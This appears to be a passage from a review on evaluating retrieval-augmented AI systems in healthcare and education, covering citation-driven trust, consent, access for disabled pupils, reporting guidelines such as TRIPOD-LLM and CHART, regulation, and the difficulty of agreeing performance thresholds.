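Citations can lead a doctor to accept a wrong answer even if the doctor never opens them. Researchers could measure this effect by giving doctors a mix of right and wrong answers and adding citations to a random selection. Suppose that with citations, doctors accept 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, compared with 80% and 30% without. If 95% of the system's answers are right, citations would lead doctors to accept 95 more right answers and 10 more wrong ones per 1,000 answers. A survey measuring only doctors' trust in the system would detect the higher trust but not the extra errors.

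Researchers can also judge reliance in real care. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, an expert panel did this by reviewing how clinicians responded to red alerts. A similar review of a retrieval system could compare decisions made with and without citations.

When a cited source is wrong, someone has to notice, correct it and contact the people who relied on it. Even one outdated document can make a strong model abandon a correct answer. A hospital can rehearse its response by placing an outdated dosing table in a test copy of the system, then measuring how long staff take to find and remove it and checking whether the logs list every answer that used it. This would show whether the hospital can trace an error, but not which of the publisher, the developer, the hospital or the doctor should answer for the harm.

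The 23 studies that reported ethics approval, an exemption or a waiver did not necessarily ask patients for consent, because a waiver can allow research without it. Removing names from records doesn't amount to consent either. A hospital could check that patients understood its notice by asking them whether the system would search their records and how they could refuse. It could also withdraw a test patient's permission and check that the patient's notes no longer appeared in searches, stored answers or backup indexes. Retrieval helps here, because deleting a passage from an index is much easier than removing it from a trained model. Miao and colleagues call for systems that handle changes in consent as they happen.

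### Children, student records and access to learning

Children tell tutors things that have nothing to do with the lesson. A pupil might write that she is afraid to go home, and the school may want the tutor to alert a particular member of staff. A privacy score that counted every disclosure as a leak would penalise the right response. Evaluators could include such messages in simulated conversations, then check who receives the information and whether it later appears in an answer to a classmate. Parents may have to give permission for young children, but the child's own wishes matter too. When a class uses the tutor every day, a pupil can refuse only if the school offers an equally good alternative.

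Keeping a separate collection for each course, as CourseChat does, stops a tutor from mixing up course materials. A tutor that searches grades or support plans also needs access rules for each person. The school could test these rules by using one student's account to ask about another student, and one teacher's account to ask about a class that someone else teaches. It could also ask the tutor the same science question before and after adding a dyslexia diagnosis to an invented student's record, and have teachers compare the explanations. A clearer layout might help the student, but easier science would hold back someone who only needed help with reading.

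Average scores are especially poor at showing whether a tutor works for pupils with disabilities. If it works for 997 of 1,000 pupils and fails for all three who are blind, its success rate is 99.7%. Evaluators should have pupils who use screen readers, captions or dictation try the same tasks as everyone else, and report each barrier these pupils meet. Errors that look minor can matter more to these pupils. A transcript with "GASB" in place of "fugacity" would annoy most students but could make a lecture incomprehensible to a deaf student who relied on it.

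Access to a tutor is also unequal if some students have a slow connection at home, share a device or can't afford the paid version. A school can compare these students' use and exam results with other students', but equal use doesn't guarantee equal benefit. The University of Maryland trial, for example, found limited evidence of a larger loss among first-generation students.

Dependence on a tutor is harder to measure than use. A student who asks for more help in November than in September may have become dependent, or the course may have become harder. Researchers could switch off the tutor in randomly chosen weeks and compare its users with students who had never had it. If the users gave up sooner or solved fewer problems in those weeks, that would be evidence of dependence. An end-of-term exam would miss this if the users had recovered by then.

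### Ethics as governance

One could argue that these questions belong to ethics boards, school leaders and the law, and that scores only make them look settled. If patients have refused to let a hospital index their notes, a leak rate of zero doesn't make indexing them acceptable. Developers may also improve only what the test measures. Guan and colleagues say that their scores should supplement human oversight, not replace it.

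The argument is right about permission and responsibility, but governance can also fail without measurement. A hospital committee that required every system to include a privacy instruction would have to test each system to know whether the instruction worked. In the MedPriv-Bench results, this rule would have cut Claude Haiku 4.5's leak rate by 28 percentage points without reducing Qwen 3.6's.

| Matter | What evaluators can score | What people have to decide |
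|---|---|---|
| Privacy | How often the system reveals an invented fact | Who may see which facts, and for what purpose |
| Group and language differences | Gaps in accuracy, completeness and retrieval | Which differences are unjust, and how large a gap to tolerate |
| Choice of sources | How much of the guidance on an agreed list is in the corpus | Whose guidance belongs on the list |
| Trust in citations | How often users accept right and wrong answers | How many extra errors the benefits can justify |
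| Responsibility | Time taken to trace and remove a faulty source | Who has to act, and who answers for the harm |
| Consent | Whether people understand the notice and whether refusal works | Which uses need consent, and who can give it for a child |
| Dependence | What students can do when the tool is unavailable | Which skills they still need to have without it |

Even where a score exists, someone has to decide what score is acceptable. The 100-word limit cut GPT-5-nano's leak rate by about 40 points and its usefulness by 0.35 points out of 5. The limit may have removed only padding, or it may have removed a warning that a patient with nowhere to refrigerate his injections needed another drug. Clinicians and patients would have to read the shortened answers to decide whether the reduction in leaks justified the loss of usefulness.

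## Reporting guidelines, regulation and the search for a common standard

A hospital deciding how many privacy leaks or wrong doses it can accept may look for an official standard, but people use the word "standard" for three kinds of document.

| Kind of standard | What it would settle for a system that answers dosing questions | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting guideline | What researchers should disclose about their test of the system | Several exist, with gaps on retrieval |
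| Rules for use | What the developer and the hospital must do before doctors use the system | Exist in part and differ by country |
| Performance standard | Which questions to test, how to score the answers and what score is enough | None with general acceptance |

Researchers can follow a reporting guideline exactly and still be describing a poor system. A developer can meet the legal requirements for selling a product without publishing a faithfulness score.

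### TRIPOD-LLM, CHART and DECIDE-AI

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for medical research with 19 main items and 50 subitems. Of the subitems, 32 apply to every study, and the rest depend on the study's design and task. All researchers have to name the model and its version and explain how they developed their prompts. If people judged the answers, the researchers also have to report the judges' qualifications and level of agreement. Most healthcare retrieval studies with human reviewers have not reported the level of agreement.

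The guideline covers retrieval systems, and its glossary defines the method, but no item in the published checklist names the corpus, the passage length or the search program. The items on data sources concern the datasets for training, tuning or evaluating a model. A hospital's prescribing guide is none of these, because the model reads it only while answering a question. A careful team might describe the guide under the item on data preprocessing, but a team that left it out could still complete the checklist. These are some of the details a reader would need:

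| Detail | Why it matters for the enoxaparin question |
|---|---|
| Corpus version and date of indexing | An earlier edition of the guide may give a different dose |
| Passage length and treatment of tables | The doses may have lost their column headings |
| Type of search and embedding model | One search may find the drug's name where another ranks it too low |
| Number of passages, reranker and filter | The system may find the kidney table and then discard it |
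| Citation rule | The model may be free to cite papers it never received |

Zhao and colleagues argue that researchers should report such details in their own right, not as minor technical matters. Otherwise, when two systems with similar published descriptions behave differently because of their documents, readers may attribute the difference to the language model. Conversely, a team may attribute a gain to a new search method when it came from a better prompt or a change in answer format.

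The Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART) covers studies of chatbots that summarise clinical evidence or give health advice. *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* (2025) explains its 12 items and 39 subitems. According to Huo and colleagues (2025), the tool's development included a systematic review, a survey process to seek consensus among 531 stakeholders, and meetings of a 48-member panel. The EQUATOR Network, which catalogues reporting guidelines for health research, records that six journals published the guideline simultaneously.

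Two studies from 2026 show what CHART adds in practice. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, on vitamin D deficiency in children, stresses the need to identify the model, because the model behind a chatbot's name may change over time. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, on vegetarian and vegan diets, recorded the dates and location of its queries and how the researchers accessed each chatbot. It evaluated the product a user sees, not the language model alone. This approach suits retrieval systems well, since a developer can replace the documents behind a chatbot without changing its name. But even if researchers record all of this, readers may still not know which passages the chatbot retrieved.

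CHART also has a subitem on permission to use copyrighted data, which is relevant to any corpus of textbooks or journal articles. In one completed form, *Appendix A. CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram*, the researchers marked both this subitem and the item that calls for a study protocol "N/A". Readers therefore have to look at the entries, because a completed checklist doesn't mean that the team supplied everything on it.

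DECIDE-AI, published in 2022, covers studies in which clinicians first use an AI decision tool with real patients. Researchers who follow it report who the users were and how they were trained, changes to the system during the study, how often users followed the system's advice, and any errors or malfunctions. These items would fit a workflow pilot of a retrieval system, but the guideline predates ChatGPT and has no items specific to retrieval.

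The guidelines also help only if researchers follow them. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*, a 2025 review of 23 studies, applied the TRIPOD-LLM checklist and found that the studies often omitted details of the model and prompts and seldom shared code. Many of these studies probably came out before the checklist, so the review is better evidence of poor reporting than of the checklist's effect. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, published in March 2026, reaches a similar conclusion about radiology. It also points out that a model can give different outputs for the same input, because it chooses words partly at random. If a study ran each question once and didn't report this, readers can't tell whether the model would consistently give a correct answer or did so by chance.

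Better reporting would make weak tests easier to recognise without making them stronger. Gallifant and colleagues state that TRIPOD-LLM is not a tool for judging quality and does not prescribe how to evaluate a model. A team that tested a model on ten easy questions with one reviewer could therefore comply fully by reporting those details.

### Guidance written for retrieval

At least two sets of guidance deal specifically with retrieval in medicine. One is GUIDE-RAG, which a team at Vanderbilt University Medical Center published in 2025 for developers of clinical systems. It is based on a review of 20 studies that compared language models with and without retrieval. In the pooled results, retrieval multiplied the odds of a good result by 1.35 (plausible range 1.19 to 1.53).

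Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the gain in percentage points depends on the starting point. Accuracy of 70% would rise to about 76%, while accuracy of 90% would rise to about 92%. The pooled figure combines different tasks, documents and scoring methods, and the models are now old. It suggests that retrieval helped on average in those studies, but a hospital can't use it to decide how good its own system has to be.

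Zhao and colleagues arrange their guidance on evaluation by setting. For an offline test, they suggest scoring retrieval and final answers, adding at least one check that the evidence supports the answer, and reporting the corpus, search method and model. For simulated cases, they recommend a safety measure that suits the task. In a prospective clinical study, they suggest that researchers also analyse patient groups separately and define in advance what counts as an incident. Once a system is in routine use, the hospital should make clear who is responsible for monitoring it. They list "surveillance without remediation", in which staff record problems that nobody fixes, as one possible failure.

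They describe this as a practice-oriented synthesis, not a validated checklist or a sequence of stages that every system must complete. The caution is justified because so few of the studies they reviewed took place in patient care that there is little experience on which to base advice about later stages. The guidance also sets no pass marks, so a hospital would know that it needs a threshold for withdrawing the system but would have to decide for itself whether one wrong enoxaparin dose a month is enough to do so.

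### Rules for putting a system into use

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets the exclusion in guidance that it revised in January 2026. The software has to meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
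3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

A retrieval system that shows a doctor the kidney dosing table beside its answer could well qualify. A chatbot that advises dialysis patients on their own diet would not meet the third condition. The fourth condition resembles citation correctness, but the FDA sets no minimum score for it. A citation to the wrong paper gives the doctor no real basis for the dose, so developers who rely on the exclusion have good reason to measure citation precision, even though no rule mentions it.

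The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, places stricter duties on systems it classes as high-risk. As adopted, this class includes AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs assessment by an outside body. In education, it includes systems that decide admissions, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education a student should receive or monitor exams for cheating. A tutor that only finds passages in lecture notes would probably not be high-risk, but it probably would be if it also marked students' work and used the marks to steer their learning.

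The original timetable applied these duties from August 2026 for educational uses and August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed moving the dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the supporting technical standards were not ready. Under either timetable, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act sets no numerical threshold. The system's instructions must state its level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. One developer could report accuracy on an exam benchmark while another reported faithfulness to a local guide, and a hospital could not compare the two.

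The Coalition for Health AI, a US non-profit whose members include health systems and technology companies, publishes voluntary guidance. In September 2025, the coalition and the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, issued guidance on the responsible use of AI. The coalition also provides a template for a model card, a short document on a system's purpose, limits and test results. Gallifant and colleagues expect such organisations to help produce and verify model cards, and argue that TRIPOD-LLM should inform their work. A shared template makes missing information easier to spot, but systems can be compared fairly only if their developers ran the same tests.

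The UK Department for Education's product safety standards for generative AI in schools in England cover filtering of harmful content, monitoring, security, privacy, intellectual property, testing and governance. A January 2026 revision added pupils' cognitive and emotional development, mental health and manipulation. An AI tutor that supplies finished homework answers could fall short on cognitive development, even if the answers are faithful to the textbook. The department sets no minimum retrieval or faithfulness score, so schools can use the standards to question suppliers but not to rank tutors by how well they search.

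### Metrics without agreed thresholds

Mehta and colleagues note that several teams define their own metrics, and take this as a sign that no benchmarking standard for retrieval-augmented generation is widely accepted. Amugongo and colleagues also report a lack of standardised evaluation frameworks in healthcare. Shared tasks such as BioGen come closest to a common standard, but they rank systems, and the top-ranked system may still be too unreliable to use on a hospital ward.

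Existing thresholds usually come from individual teams. The developers of the LEA tutor aimed for 0.80 on the quality of its feedback, while QUEST gives 0.7 as an example threshold for agreement between reviewers, not for the system they review. Another hospital or university could not tell from either figure what risk it would be accepting.

Some popular metrics would be a poor basis for a threshold. Mehta and colleagues tested metrics on sentences they had altered in eight ways, including synonyms, reordering, negation and changed numbers. BERTScore and similar metrics did best overall but failed badly on numbers and negation. An answer with ten times the correct enoxaparin dose could therefore score nearly as well as the correct answer. Metrics based on the retrieved context performed close to chance. The test sentences were synthetic, so results might differ for real answers, but a metric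 that can't reliably detect a changed number is unsuitable for approving a dosing system.

A language-model judge may detect the number, but the result then depends on which judge is used. If a regulator required a faithfulness score of 0.9 without naming the judge, a developer could try several and submit the most favourable result. If the regulator named one, it would need a plan for when the company withdrew that model. Mehta and colleagues also observe that the makers of evaluation frameworks often tested them on only one dataset or on their own synthetic data.

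### Why agreement is difficult

A common test works best with a common corpus, but hospitals and lecturers adopt retrieval largely because their documents differ from everyone else's. The choice of documents may even be what a study is trying to improve. *Demo: Guide-RAG* (2025), which describes a long-COVID chatbot unrelated to the Vanderbilt guideline, found that combining clinical guidelines with systematic reviews widened coverage without retrieving irrelevant material. A test with a fixed corpus would have prevented the team from studying that choice. The team also defined three evaluation dimensions of its own, because accuracy alone does not show whether an answer supports a clinical decision. This was sensible for long COVID, but readers cannot compare the resulting scores with those from other studies.

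Evaluators who examine the same answers can reach different results if they define their terms differently. Zhao and colleagues found that rubrics for "hallucination" combine unsupported claims, factual errors, omissions and misplaced certainty in different ways. Suppose that, of 100 answers, 4 contain a true claim that no passage supports, another 3 contain a false claim that no passage supports, and another 6 omit an essential warning. The hallucination rate is 3% if only false claims count, 7% if all unsupported claims count, and 13% if omissions count too. With a limit of 5%, the system would pass only under the first definition.

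What counts as a good answer also differs between clinics and classrooms. Gallifant and colleagues point out that even within medicine there is often no single correct answer, and that the choice of metrics for generated text remains open. Experts who write a standard would have to settle many such questions in advance, including some matters of clinical judgement on which good doctors differ.

The time experts can spend grading answers limits how precisely anyone can apply an accuracy threshold. Suppose the required accuracy is 90% and a system gets 95 of 100 answers right. Its true accuracy could plausibly be from 89% to 98%, so the test doesn't show that it meets the requirement. With 190 correct out of 200, the range narrows to between 91% and 97%. If two clinicians each spend five minutes on an answer, grading 200 answers takes about 33 hours. A hospital with six uses for the system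 would need 200 hours, or 800 hours a year if it repeated the tests every quarter. Gallifant and colleagues call for investment in evaluation beyond large academic centres, which are the most likely to have that time already.

Rapid changes in models can also make a threshold obsolete. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, the test on a German mouth cancer guideline, also compared each base model's answers with and without the guideline, and found that retrieval mostly helped the weaker models. Under a rule written when models were weak, requiring retrieval to add at least five percentage points of accuracy, a system that rose from 60% to 70% would pass, while one that rose from 93% to 96% would fail despite giving far fewer wrong answers. A rule about final accuracy would avoid this problem, but a system that ignored the hospital's documents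 could pass it.

Guideline writers have tried to keep up by revising more often. Gallifant and colleagues designed TRIPOD-LLM as a living document, with an expert panel that meets every three months and can add, merge or remove items. Researchers can adapt to a new reporting item by adding a paragraph, but a new performance threshold may require a hospital to withdraw a product that passed the year before or explain why patients should keep receiving answers from it.

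### One standard or many

The argument for a single standard is strongest for buyers who can't run their own tests. A small hospital or school may have nobody who can tell whether a supplier chose a flattering metric. In the SourceCheckup study, for example, GPT-4 with web search scored much higher per statement than per response, and a supplier could truthfully advertise the higher figure. A common rule would at least require every supplier to advertise the same measure, and would let researchers pool results they now have to describe study by study.

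A single test also has drawbacks that its supporters may underestimate. Developers would train and tune their systems for it, and a public question set can lose its value, as MedQA did once a system scored 100%. The organisers could keep the questions secret and replace them regularly, but hospitals would then have to trust scores from a test they could not inspect. Gallifant and colleagues warn against treating single estimates as universal validation, since a model's performance can vary between sites and over time. A system with an excellent national score might still split one hospital's dosing tables incorrectly.

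Task-specific standards could set a stricter limit for dosing than for finding a page in a handbook. They would cost more to write, though sharing the work would keep the cost manageable. Suppose three specialists spend 20 minutes each on every reference answer, or one hour in total per question, and 200 hospitals need a test:

| Approach | Total expert time | Time per hospital |
|---|---|---|
| One general set of 1,000 questions | 1,000 hours | 5 hours |
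| Twenty task-specific sets of 200 questions | 4,000 hours | 20 hours |
| A separate set of 200 questions at every hospital, for one task only | 40,000 hours | 200 hours |

On these assumptions, twenty shared sets cost a tenth as much as having every hospital write its own. The figures leave out updates, the grading of each system's answers, and local corrections, such as changing a reference answer when a hospital's guide gives a different dose.

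A workable compromise would be to standardise definitions and reporting for everyone, and to share questions and thresholds only among users with the same task. Adding the corpus version, passage length and search method to an existing checklist would take researchers perhaps an hour per study, since they already have the information. Agreeing on a threshold would take much longer. For dosing, current practice is one defensible starting point. If doctors who look up enoxaparin by hand choose the wrong dose for 4 in 100 patients with severe kidney disease, doctors who use the system should make fewer errors than that. Many hospitals probably don't know their current error rate and would have to measure it before setting a limit.
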